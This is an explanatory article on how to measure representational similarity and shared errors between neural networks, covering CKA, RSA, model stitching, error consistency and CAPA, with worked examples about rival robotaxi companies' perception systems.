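The most useful score depends on what the policies do with the faint pattern. If network A's policy uses it to decide whether to drive over an object, CKA hides an important difference. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which deleting faint patterns from a representation barely changed CKA, even when the deletion made simple classifiers that used the representation significantly less accurate.

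Kornblith and colleagues found evidence in favour of CKA when they trained ten image networks of the same design from different random starting points and used each measure to match their layers. The fourth layer of one network, for example, should be most similar to the fourth layer of another. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for averaged canonical correlation. The gap was much smaller for Transformers, the design behind most language models. Every measure passed the test on those networks, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

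Procrustes has an advantage for comparing the networks of more than two companies. Unlike CKA, it is a true distance, so if Waymo's network were close to Zoox's and Zoox's were close to Tesla's, Waymo's could not be far from Tesla's.

### Nearest-neighbour overlap

A simpler approach is to list the k scenes closest to each scene in each network and check how far the lists overlap. For scene i, the score is

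|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / |N_A(i) ∪ N_B(i)|

which is the number of scenes on both lists divided by the number on either. The engineer then averages over all scenes. This is also known as Jaccard similarity.

In the four-scene example with k = 1, cars A and B have the same nearest neighbour for every scene, so their overlap is 1, although their RSA score was 0.89. Cars A and C have no nearest neighbours in common, so their overlap is 0. The overlap does not depend on how far apart the groups are or, with larger k, on the order of the neighbours on each list. A hybrid measure called CKNNA computes CKA using only pairs of scenes that are close neighbours in both networks. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula.

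| Measure | What it compares | Changes that don't affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with ranks | Order of the distances between scenes | Rotation, reflection, and any rescaling of the distances that keeps their order |
| Linear CKA | Scene-by-scene products of activations | Rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling |
| Canonical correlation | Best-correlated combinations of units | Anything a linear layer could undo |
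| Procrustes distance | Positions of the scenes after the best rotation | Rotation and reflection, and overall size if the engineer rescales first |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which scenes lie closest to each scene | Anything that leaves each scene with the same neighbours |

### The same geometry with opposite signs

Suppose two networks each summarise a scene in a single number. Network A gives the pedestrian 3, the cyclist 1, the van −1 and the bag −3. Network B gives them −3, −1, 1 and 3. The correlation is −1, so linear CKA is 1. RSA and canonical correlation also give 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0 because a reflection turns one set of numbers into the other. Klabunde and colleagues use a flipped sign as an intuitive example of representations that count as equivalent.

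But suppose A's policy learned to brake whenever the number is above zero. If it received B's numbers, it would brake for the van and the bag and drive on towards the pedestrian and the cyclist.

The two networks have the same geometry, meaning they arrange the scenes in the same way, but their representations are not interchangeable. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) makes a similar point about layers within one network, where high CKA shows similar geometry but doesn't show that one layer merely copies another. The flipped sign matters only if one car uses the other's features, because each policy learned to use its own encoder's output.

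### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. An engineer takes network A's encoder and network B's policy, joins them with a small new layer, and trains only that layer. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, describes a version in which the training adjusts the connecting layer T to minimise

average over inputs of ℓ(f_A(h_A), f_B(T h_A))

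where h_A is A's representation of an input, f_A and f_B are the later parts of the two networks, and ℓ measures how much their outputs differ. In the flipped-sign example, T would learn to multiply by −1, and B's policy would then respond correctly to A's numbers. Unlike a similarity score, successful stitching also provides a translator. It costs much more, however, because every pair of networks needs its own training run.

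The connecting layer has to be simple, because a large one could learn to solve much of the driving problem itself, and the test would then show little about the original networks. Grant points out problems that remain even with a simple layer. Stitching works in only one direction at a time. The layer may use information that A's encoder retains but A's policy never acts on, such as the colour of the kerb. The layer also needs to produce only one workable representation for each action, however varied B's own representations are. Grant cites Smith and colleagues, who successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks. So a successful stitch shows that B can use what A represents, but not that the two networks do the task in the same way.

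### Swapping part of a representation

To address these problems, Grant developed Model Alignment Search, which swaps only part of a representation. Suppose car A's activations come from a scene where a cyclist is about to swing out, and car B's from one where the cyclist is riding straight on. An engineer replaces the part of B's representation that affects its decision with the corresponding part of A's, then runs B's policy. If the two parts carry the same information in matching form, B should now slow down.

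To find those parts, the method learns a rotation for each network, Q_A and Q_B, that gathers the relevant information into a few coordinates. For two networks of equal width, the altered representation is

h_B′ = Q_B⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

where D keeps the chosen coordinates and I − D keeps the others. The score is the share of held-out swaps after which the receiving network behaves as it should. The method swaps in both directions, and Grant reports the worse of the two results.

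Grant's main tests used small networks that read a series of up to 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number of symbols. Some were recurrent networks, which update a running internal state as each symbol arrives, and others were Transformers, which can access the whole series. CKA and RSA suggested considerable similarity between the internal states of the two kinds, but swapping states between them mostly failed. Grant attributes this to the Transformers recomputing the count at every step, as earlier work had found, so changing their state at one step doesn't change the count they use later.

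RSA could also underestimate similarity. It gave a low score to the input layers of recurrent networks that differed only in their random starting points, even though swapping these layers worked well. Replacing the rank correlation with an ordinary correlation raised the score almost to its maximum, so the low score came partly from the choice of correlation measure.

The method needs one rotation per network, whereas stitching needs one layer for each ordered pair of networks. Ten companies would need 10 rotations rather than 90 stitching layers, although Grant tested only two networks at a time. A more serious obstacle for rival companies is that the method requires altering both networks. Grant therefore also tested a variant in which one network supplies only recorded activations, which a company might agree to share. This variant found better swaps into the closed network than stitching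 did, but confirming that the swaps work still requires access to that network. The method also can't guarantee that the swapped part contains only relevant information.

### Two cars never receive the same data

Every measure above requires corresponding rows of the two tables to refer to the same input. Studies of image networks can meet this requirement by giving both networks the same image files, but the networks in two cars in traffic can't receive the same input because the cars have different sensors and can't occupy the same place at the same moment.

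Mismatched inputs can make identical networks look different. Suppose two cars run the same one-unit network, and their different viewpoints each add independent variation to its activation, with a quarter of the variance of the real signal. The correlation between the cars' activations is then 1/1.25 = 0.8, and CKA is 0.8² = 0.64. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024) uses CKA to compare the activations of one network, which estimates a person's pulse from video, on two datasets. It similarly warns that the score could partly reflect a simple mismatch between the recordings.

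Engineers could try to solve the problem by recording a drive with one vehicle and running both networks on the log, so that each row refers to the same moment seen from the same place. But each network learned from its own company's sensors. A camera-only network could run on the camera images in a Waymo log, though the lenses and mounting positions would differ from those in its training data. A network that needs lidar couldn't run on a log from a Tesla. A test vehicle carrying both companies' sensors would remove most of this mismatch, but the companies would have to cooperate to build one.

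In simulation, an engineer can place each virtual car at exactly the same spot and generate the data that its own sensors would produce. The engineer can also move a cyclist ten centimetres to the left, or replace a plastic bag with a rock, and see whether both networks' representations shift. However, both networks might react to some flaw in the simulated lidar or lighting, and their agreement score would then be a poor measure of how well they agree on real streets.

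The third option is to match real scenes. Two cars drive past the same van a few seconds apart, and the engineer pairs their recordings by time and location. Each network gets real data from its own sensors, but the viewpoints differ and the cyclist has moved between recordings. To estimate how much these differences lower the score, the engineer could first send two cars from the same company past the scenes. If those two cars score only 0.70, a score of 0.65 between rival companies would be close to the highest the engineer could expect.

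Replay on a shared test vehicle would give the cleanest comparison for ordinary driving. Simulation suits dangerous or rare scenes. It also suits scenes where two cars meet at a gap, since each network should see the same street from its own end. A small set of matched real scenes could then show whether the simulated results also hold in real driving.

Some methods don't require a known pairing. Goldstone and Rogosky, whose work Sucholutsky and colleagues describe, developed a way to match the concepts in two systems using only the relations within each. An engineer could do something similar with driving networks by looking for the pairing of scenes that makes the two sets of distances agree best. With few scenes, the best fit may be a wrong pairing. Cars A and C scored −0.77 when the scenes were correctly paired, but matching A's cyclist with C's van, A's van with C's bag and A's bag with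 C's cyclist raises the score to 0.89, as high as the score for cars A and B. With many varied scenes, a wrong pairing is much less likely to fit so well.

### Scores depend on the probe set

Two networks' similarity score depends on the images used to measure it, even when the inputs are perfectly paired. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) computed CKA for every pair among 64 image networks on each of 23 sets of images, from everyday photographs to medical scans. The correlation between the pairs' scores on one image set and their scores on another averaged 0.756. The ranking of network pairs therefore carried over fairly well, but the scores themselves did not. Pairs with middling scores varied the most, while pairs with very high or very low scores were more stable.

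The measured similarity between networks varied with the images used, and how much it varied depended more on how the networks were trained than on their size or design. Similarities were most consistent for self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent between networks trained to assign images to labelled categories and networks trained to match images with text. Results on aircraft photographs and medical scans often differed from results on other types of image.

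A score for driving networks measured on dry suburban streets in daylight may not hold in snow or around roadworks. Companies could report separate scores for different conditions and should be wary of comparing one company's 0.8 on its own scenes with another's 0.7 on different scenes.

Ciernik and colleagues also compared CKA with differences in accuracy. On image sets covering a narrow subject, such as flowers, networks with similar representations usually had similar accuracy. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate networks had quite different representations. Varied photographs may offer more ways to reach the right answer, for example by using the background. City streets are also varied, so two good driving networks could have quite different representations too.

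### One number for many layers

A network has many layers, so an engineer who wants a single similarity score has to combine scores from different layers, and the method can matter a lot. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, researchers took pairs of language models and computed CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other. In their main analysis, they averaged all of these values. Because this average includes comparisons between early and late layers, a model can score below 1 against itself. The highest score in the study was 0.92, for the model phi-4 paired with itself.

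The researchers also tried matching each layer with its most similar layer in the other model and averaging only those scores. With this method, identical models score 1. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model scored 0.106 with the first method and 0.288 with the second, so either score is hard to interpret without a description of the method.

Standard linear CKA can also overstate agreement when networks have many units relative to the number of inputs. If two networks have 1,000 units each and their activations are independent random noise, their CKA on 1,000 scenes is about 0.5. With 9,000 units each, it is about 0.9. With so many units, all the scenes are roughly equally far apart in both networks, which the formula counts as agreement. A corrected version of CKA largely removes this effect, and Klabunde and colleagues' survey cites recent work recommending it, especially when units outnumber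 inputs.

### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

Davari and colleagues copied an image network's activations for 10,000 training pictures, then moved a single point in the copy further and further away. CKA between the original and the copy eventually fell close to zero, although the other 9,999 points were identical.

One extreme activation can lower CKA far more than it lowers RSA with ranks. Suppose two networks, each measured on one feature, agree exactly on 1,000 scenes, except that low sun drives one network's activation for one scene to an enormous value. If that scene was originally one standard deviation from the average, CKA falls towards 1/999, or about 0.001, as the value grows. RSA with ranks would stay above 0.98, because the scene takes part in only 999 of the 499,500 distances. A large gap between the two measures is therefore a reason to check for outliers.

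In another test, Davari and colleagues moved the representations of all the pictures in one class in a direction that left the classes just as easy to separate. CKA dropped quickly to near zero, but a single simple classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Two driving networks could differ in a similar way if one placed cyclists further from everything else but both treated them the same.

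They also retrained a network to change the CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. The original network classified 85.9% of test pictures correctly, and versions retrained to make the scores as high or as low as possible classified 85.4% or 85.5% correctly. The researchers could also make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot with almost no loss of accuracy.

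These networks were deliberately manipulated, and Davari and colleagues say some of the problems may not arise in many ordinary uses. They advise particular caution when the person comparing networks doesn't know how one was trained, which would be normal between rival car companies. If a regulator required a minimum CKA score, a company could train its network to reach it without changing how its cars drive.

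CKA can also be misleadingly high. Davari and colleagues compared three networks: one trained normally, one trained on random labels and one untrained. Their early layers had high CKA scores, although they detected visibly different patterns that were not equally useful.

### Testing the measures against each other

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that compares how well 24 measures work on six tests, using networks for images, language and graphs (data about connected items, such as papers that cite each other). In each test, the researchers knew, or had good reason to expect, which networks should look more alike. No measure did best throughout. CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which researchers use much less often, was the best overall choice for images.

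One test resembles the problem of cyclists in bright vests. The researchers added an artificial clue to the training data that gave away the correct answer. The clue was always reliable for some networks and less reliable or useless for others, so the networks learned to depend on it to different degrees. In the image example that the paper reports in detail, CKA, RSA and nearest-neighbour overlap all separated these groups perfectly. All three did much worse on BERT, a language network. The image result suggests that comparing activations can reveal when two image networks rely on different features. But the researchers used probe images in which the clue was random, so the networks' answers would probably have differed as well. An engineer who didn't suspect that a network relied on vests might never think to include cyclists without them in the probe images.

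The benchmark also tested whether networks with less similar representations gave more different answers. In the same image example, the link was modest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, CKA scored 0.30, nearest-neighbour overlap 0.36 and RSA 0.12. The networks in this test differed only in their random starting points, so the differences to detect were fairly small. Networks from rival companies would differ in far more ways, but none of the benchmark's image networks was a driving network.

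## Measuring agreement in responses and mistakes

RSA, CKA and model stitching all need access to a network's activations. Companies do not open their networks to rivals, so an outsider can usually compare only responses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares language models by their outputs, partly because this works for any design and for models whose weights are private.

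Two car companies could measure agreement between their networks by running them on a shared set of recorded scenes and exchanging only the answers, such as "cyclist" or "no cyclist". Without this cooperation, an observer can record only what the cars do on the street, which also depends on differences in driving policy.

### Correcting for accuracy

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of scenes for which two systems give the same answer. Its serious flaw is that accurate systems agree often just because both are usually right. Suppose two detectors each judge whether a cyclist is present, and each is correct in 90% of scenes. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of scenes and both are wrong in 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two detectors that are each 99% correct would agree on about 98%, even if their errors were also independent.

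Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a correction that they call error consistency. They score each answer as right or wrong, then apply Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two people rating the same material agree more than they would by luck:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of inputs on which both systems are right or both are wrong. If a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies, the share expected from independent errors is

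c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Kappa is 0 if errors are independent, 1 if the systems always err together, and negative if they err together less often than they would by chance. Suppose the two detectors, each 90% accurate, actually agree on 90% of scenes.

| Out of 100 scenes | Independent errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 85 |
| Only A right | 9 | 5 |
| Only B right | 9 | 5 |
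| Both wrong | 1 | 5 |
| Agreement | 82 | 90 |

Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The detectors are both wrong on the same scene five times as often as independent detectors would be. Two detectors that are each 99% accurate and agree on 98.5% of scenes have higher raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.24.

When two systems are equally accurate, kappa equals the error correlation r in the joint error formula. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. If detector B copies detector A's result, right or wrong, in some fraction of scenes and otherwise errs independently at the same rate as A, kappa equals that fraction. The detectors in the table therefore behave as if B copied A in 44% of scenes.

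Kappa is harder to interpret when the detectors' accuracies differ. If one detector is 95% correct and the other 80%, kappa can't exceed 0.35, even if the weaker detector repeats every mistake the stronger one makes. If exactly one detector is perfect, kappa is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy, and if both are perfect, kappa is undefined.

Estimating kappa precisely also takes a lot of data. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers and found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials, and wider for classifiers that were nearly always right. Two detectors that each err in 1% of scenes would each make about four mistakes in 400 scenes, so one more or one fewer shared mistake would change the score considerably. Engineers could fill the probe set with difficult scenes to collect more errors, but the score would not reflect ordinary driving.

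### Different mistakes and degrees of confidence

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. If one network labels a cyclist as a pedestrian and another labels the cyclist as a plastic bag, the scene counts as agreement because both are wrong. But the first network's car would probably give the cyclist room, and the second's might not.

Goel and colleagues also object that error consistency ignores confidence. Two networks that put the probability of a cyclist at 51% and 49% give opposite answers although they hardly differ, while two that put it at 99% and 51% give the same answer. Their alternative, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the form of kappa but uses the probabilities. For each input, it multiplies the two systems' probabilities for each possible answer and adds up the products. The total is the chance that the systems would give the same answer if each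 picked one at random according to its own probabilities.

Suppose the options are cyclist, pedestrian and object, and the right answer is cyclist. Network A gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and network B gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their agreement on this scene is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49. CAPA compares the average of these values with the agreement expected from two independent systems that spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong answers. With k options per input, this is

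c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the systems give to the right answer. If A and B average 0.7 and 0.6, the expected agreement is 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48. If their observed agreement averages 0.49, CAPA is 0.01/0.52, or about 0.02.

Two identical networks get a CAPA score of 1 only if they are always certain of their answers. A network that assigned a probability of 0.7 to the right answer and 0.2 and 0.1 to the wrong ones in every scene would score only about 0.01 when compared with itself. A low CAPA score can therefore mean that two networks are uncertain rather than different.

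*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. This distinguishes mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian from mistaking a cyclist for a bag, but it doesn't measure how often both systems err. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pedestrian is present, the result is always 100% because there is only one wrong answer. The measure would therefore be useless for comparing how two cars miss pedestrians, the case where shared errors matter most.

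### Mistakes that networks share

Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen standard image networks and a group of people on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, the networks' mistakes were more consistent with one another than people's were, whatever the networks' design. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three. Klein and colleagues later confirmed the general gap between people and machines but found that many reported differences between individual networks were too small to be statistically reliable.

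Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to be using the same strategy. All their networks had also learned from the same photo collection, ImageNet, which may partly explain the similarity.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. One of their datasets held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models.

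Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the models. An outsider can therefore find a likely link between two systems without seeing inside either.

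To test the effect of accuracy more directly, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. The effect was stronger in models that had received extra training to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. The researchers did not establish the cause. If driving networks follow the same trend, rival companies' cars will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but they will have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

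### Choosing a different family

Pairing systems from different makers is an obvious way to avoid shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 language models from five families, including Llama and Qwen, judge whether claims were true. They read each model's answer from both its text output and its activations. To read the activations, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate true claims from false ones. One kind, the mass-mean probe, uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while the other, the logistic probe, fits the dividing line directly.

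| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probes: error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean probes: both accept a false claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probes: error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic probes: both accept a false claim | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. This is because correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors under the joint error formula. The other half would have occurred even if the errors were independent, since each model was wrong fairly often. The lower correlation reduced the joint error rate by about one percentage point, while the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

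Part of the result came from the choice of models. Two families had only one model each. These two models appeared only in cross-family pairs and were less accurate than average. Without these models, the rate for logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families, and the rates for mass-mean probes stayed at 9.8% and 8.9%.

The same study gives some evidence on how much an outsider loses by seeing only outputs. Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the text verdicts to accept as many claims as the mass-mean probes did. Both models in a pair then accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time when judged by their text and 9.1% when judged by their probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text (0.28 compared with 0.25).

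### Finding shared errors without labels

Error consistency, CAPA and the measure used by Kim and colleagues all require known correct answers. For driving, this usually means paying people to label every object in thousands of scenes. If one company's network graded another's to save money, mistakes they shared would count as correct answers. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen language model, acting as judge, rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

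Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two systems share some errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both contradicts itself, and if two models do this, they have both accepted the false claim, whichever it is. The rate at which this happens, which the researchers call the consistency floor, is a lower bound on the models' rate of shared errors.

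In the worked example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the real rate of shared error is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, which puts the floor at 6%. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim. Their answers are consistent, so they can't be distinguished from correct answers without labels.

The method thus works best for systems that contradict themselves often. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes to everything, Gorbett and colleagues found that the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of shared errors in text outputs, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. They also proved that unlabelled answers can't support a higher floor without further assumptions, and that the only guaranteed upper limit is the rate at which both models accept the same claim. That limit is too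 high to be very useful, because it counts every claim both models accept as a possible mistake.

An engineer could try something similar with two cars at a gap. Flipping a picture of the street left to right moves the obstruction to the other side, so "The obstruction is on the left" must be true of exactly one of the two pictures. If both networks say "left" for both pictures, they share at least one error. However, flipping also reverses the signs and puts traffic on the wrong side of the road, so the networks might make mistakes on the flipped picture that they would never make in real traffic.

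Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, used a related idea on real driving images to find a single detector's errors. They compared its output on pairs of similar images, either successive video frames or the left and right views from a stereo camera. If the detector found a car in only one of the two images, they treated this as a possible miss. Applied to two companies' networks, the method could identify moments when both stopped detecting the same cyclist. This would not prove an error, since the cyclist might have passed behind a van. The method would also find no inconsistency if both networks missed the cyclist in every frame.

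### Scenes that divide two networks

Two good networks will agree on most ordinary scenes, so testing them on such scenes is an inefficient way to find out how they differ. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) proposed testing networks on inputs chosen because the networks disagree about them.

For two networks A and B and two labels, such as the digits 7 and 3, an image's score is the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 7, one minus A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, and one minus B's probability for 7. Suppose A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while B gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.1 to 7. The four numbers are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8. The score is high only if both networks are confident and contradict each other. A computer can start with random noise and adjust it step by step to raise the score.

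When two networks classify an image differently, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody has labelled the image. Golan and colleagues made such controversial images for every pair among nine networks that recognised handwritten digits. They then compared the networks' classifications with the judgements of thirty people, who saw 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones. When both networks in a pair had learned only to assign labels to pictures, the image often looked meaningless to people, even though one network confidently classified it as, say, a 7 and the other as a 3. The network that best matched people's judgements had learned a model of what each digit looks like.

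Images made from noise show how networks differ, but few resemble anything a car will meet. Engineers can instead search recorded drives for real scenes where their networks disagree. *WorkIng* (2026), a collection of scenes from highway work zones, does this with three detectors. It scores each detector on each scene with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses objects or raises false alarms. One group contains scenes where the best and worst detectors differ by more than 0.4, another contains scenes where all three score above 0.7, and a third contains scenes where all three score below 0.3.

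The first group would be a good place for two companies to look for the causes of conflicting behaviour. But engineers can't find the third group, where every detector fails, by searching for disagreement, and those scenes are the dangerous ones for a pedestrian. Engineers also can't use controversial scenes to estimate how alike two networks are overall, because they chose those scenes for the disagreement.

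### Detectors on road scenes

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) come close to comparing a car that relies on cameras with one that relies on lidar. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and noted which of 187,544 labelled objects each found. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%.

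The researchers did not report kappa, but it can be calculated from these figures. The detectors had the same result, hit or miss, for 69% of objects, compared with the 49% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.39. Kappa can be calculated the same way at each distance.

| Distance from the car | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
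| 10–30 m | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.28 |
| 30–50 m | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.33 |
| Over 50 m | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.48 |
| All distances | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.39 |

Both detectors miss more objects at long range, which would by itself produce some correlation between their misses. But they also share more misses than expected within each distance band, so distance doesn't fully explain the correlation. Bicycles were especially hard to detect, and both detectors missed 46% of them.

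The comparison is mainly useful as evidence that two systems can share many errors even if one uses camera images and the other uses laser reflections. The high miss rates don't show how often a commercial car fails to notice a cyclist, because the set includes distant and largely hidden objects, each detector had only one kind of sensor, and a detection in slightly the wrong place could count as a miss.

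Hidden objects are one likely reason, since neither cameras nor lidar can see through an obstacle such as a van. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) examined which pedestrians several detectors missed on nuScenes. Being partly hidden made a pedestrian much harder to detect for all of them, especially for detectors that used cameras.

Software also affects how often systems make the same mistakes. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven camera-based detectors on the same driving-simulator images and compared all 21 pairs. For each pair, they measured the average share of objects in an image that both detectors got wrong, counting false alarms as well as misses. Two detectors from the same family, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, shared errors on 14.5% of objects. Two with different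 designs, FCOS and SSD, shared errors on only 7.1%, the lowest of any pair, although SSD was the least accurate of the five detectors whose individual accuracy they reported. A rough calculation from their results gives a kappa of about 0.7 for the YOLO pair and about 0.2 for FCOS and SSD.

They also compared changing the detector with moving the camera, and changing the detector led to fewer shared errors. YOLOv8n alone made errors on 19.4% of objects. When they added a second copy of YOLOv8n that received images from a camera 30 centimetres to the left, both copies were wrong on 15.5%. When they instead added a different detector that received the original images, both detectors were wrong on 9.6%.

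Errors in the labels can distort all of these figures. If a scene's labellers missed a parked car, two detectors that correctly find it will both appear to raise a false alarm, and kappa will rise. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-checked several widely used image collections and found objects missing from the original labels, including in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

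### How far the language results carry over

None of these road studies compared the networks of two robotaxi companies. Their detectors were trained mostly on public data, often the same data, while companies train on private recordings from their own sensors. The errors of rival companies' networks could therefore be less correlated than those of the detectors. Language models may also have more in common with each other than driving networks do, because their developers collect much of the same text from the internet.

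Networks trained on separate data can still make correlated errors. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained networks to recognise letters, digits and small photographs. Even when the networks differed in training data, design and initial weights, their errors had a correlation of about 0.6. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation but did not remove it. A special training objective could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

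None of these road-scene studies reports an equivalent of the finding that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes. But Nagao and Machida, like Kim and colleagues, found that systems with similar designs share more errors.

Gorbett and colleagues' finding that a lower error correlation barely reduces joint errors probably does not apply to driving, because it depends on how often each system is wrong. Their probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, so many joint errors would have occurred by chance. Suppose instead that two cars each miss a pedestrian once in a thousand crossings. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million crossings. With a correlation of 0.36, both would miss the pedestrian about 361 times in a million, and with a correlation of 0.26, about 261 times. When errors are rare, almost all joint errors come from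 correlation, so the same drop in correlation that made little difference to the language models would prevent more than a quarter of the cars' joint errors.

Gottschalk and colleagues considered a similar calculation for a single car. Proving directly that a perception system is safer than a human driver would take an impractical amount of labelled data. Engineers would need far less if they could test two subsystems separately and multiply their failure rates, but multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they are, even for different types of sensor. Low sun may blind a camera and leave radar unaffected, but a calibration fault can shift the sensors' data relative to one another while each sensor still appears to work normally. Two companies' cars are unlikely to develop the same calibration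 fault at the same moment, so such faults should matter less as a source of shared error between companies than within one car.

### Twenty-three cars behind one van

Cars from the same company usually run the same software, so they are likely to share far more errors than cars from different companies. A Tesla driver's video from San Francisco seems to show this effect. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026), a blog post based on the video, reports that 23 Waymos had lined up behind a van on Brannan Street. If one car's network had misread the scene, perhaps by taking a parked van for one waiting in traffic, sending more cars with the same network would not have helped.

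But Herger gives a different explanation. The van had apparently stopped in the second lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it. Each car may have perceived the van, the lane and the line correctly and then followed a rule against crossing. The video doesn't show which explanation is right, because either would produce the same queue. Waymo's engineers could test this in simulation by replacing the double line with a broken one. If the cars then passed the van, the rule probably caused the queue.

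Only the first car in the queue was directly behind the van, and each of the others had a stopped Waymo in front, so the queue also doesn't represent 23 separate judgements about the van. Other traffic can block cars too. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymos stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power and needed towing. Congestion could have trapped them even if their networks had made no mistakes.

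If the rule does explain the queue on Brannan Street, error consistency would not detect the problem. The lane would have been blocked even though every car gave the right answer about the scene and obeyed the line.

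## How alike separately trained networks turn out to be

Two Waymos represent a street alike because they run the same software. Waymo and Zoox don't train their networks to match each other, but the networks might still represent streets similarly, because both learn from American streets with the same kinds of vehicles, signs and pedestrians, and both have to predict much the same behaviour. Whether these similarities are enough is part of a wider dispute in machine learning about whether capable networks converge on a single way of representing the world.

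### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, training objectives and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should end up representing that world.

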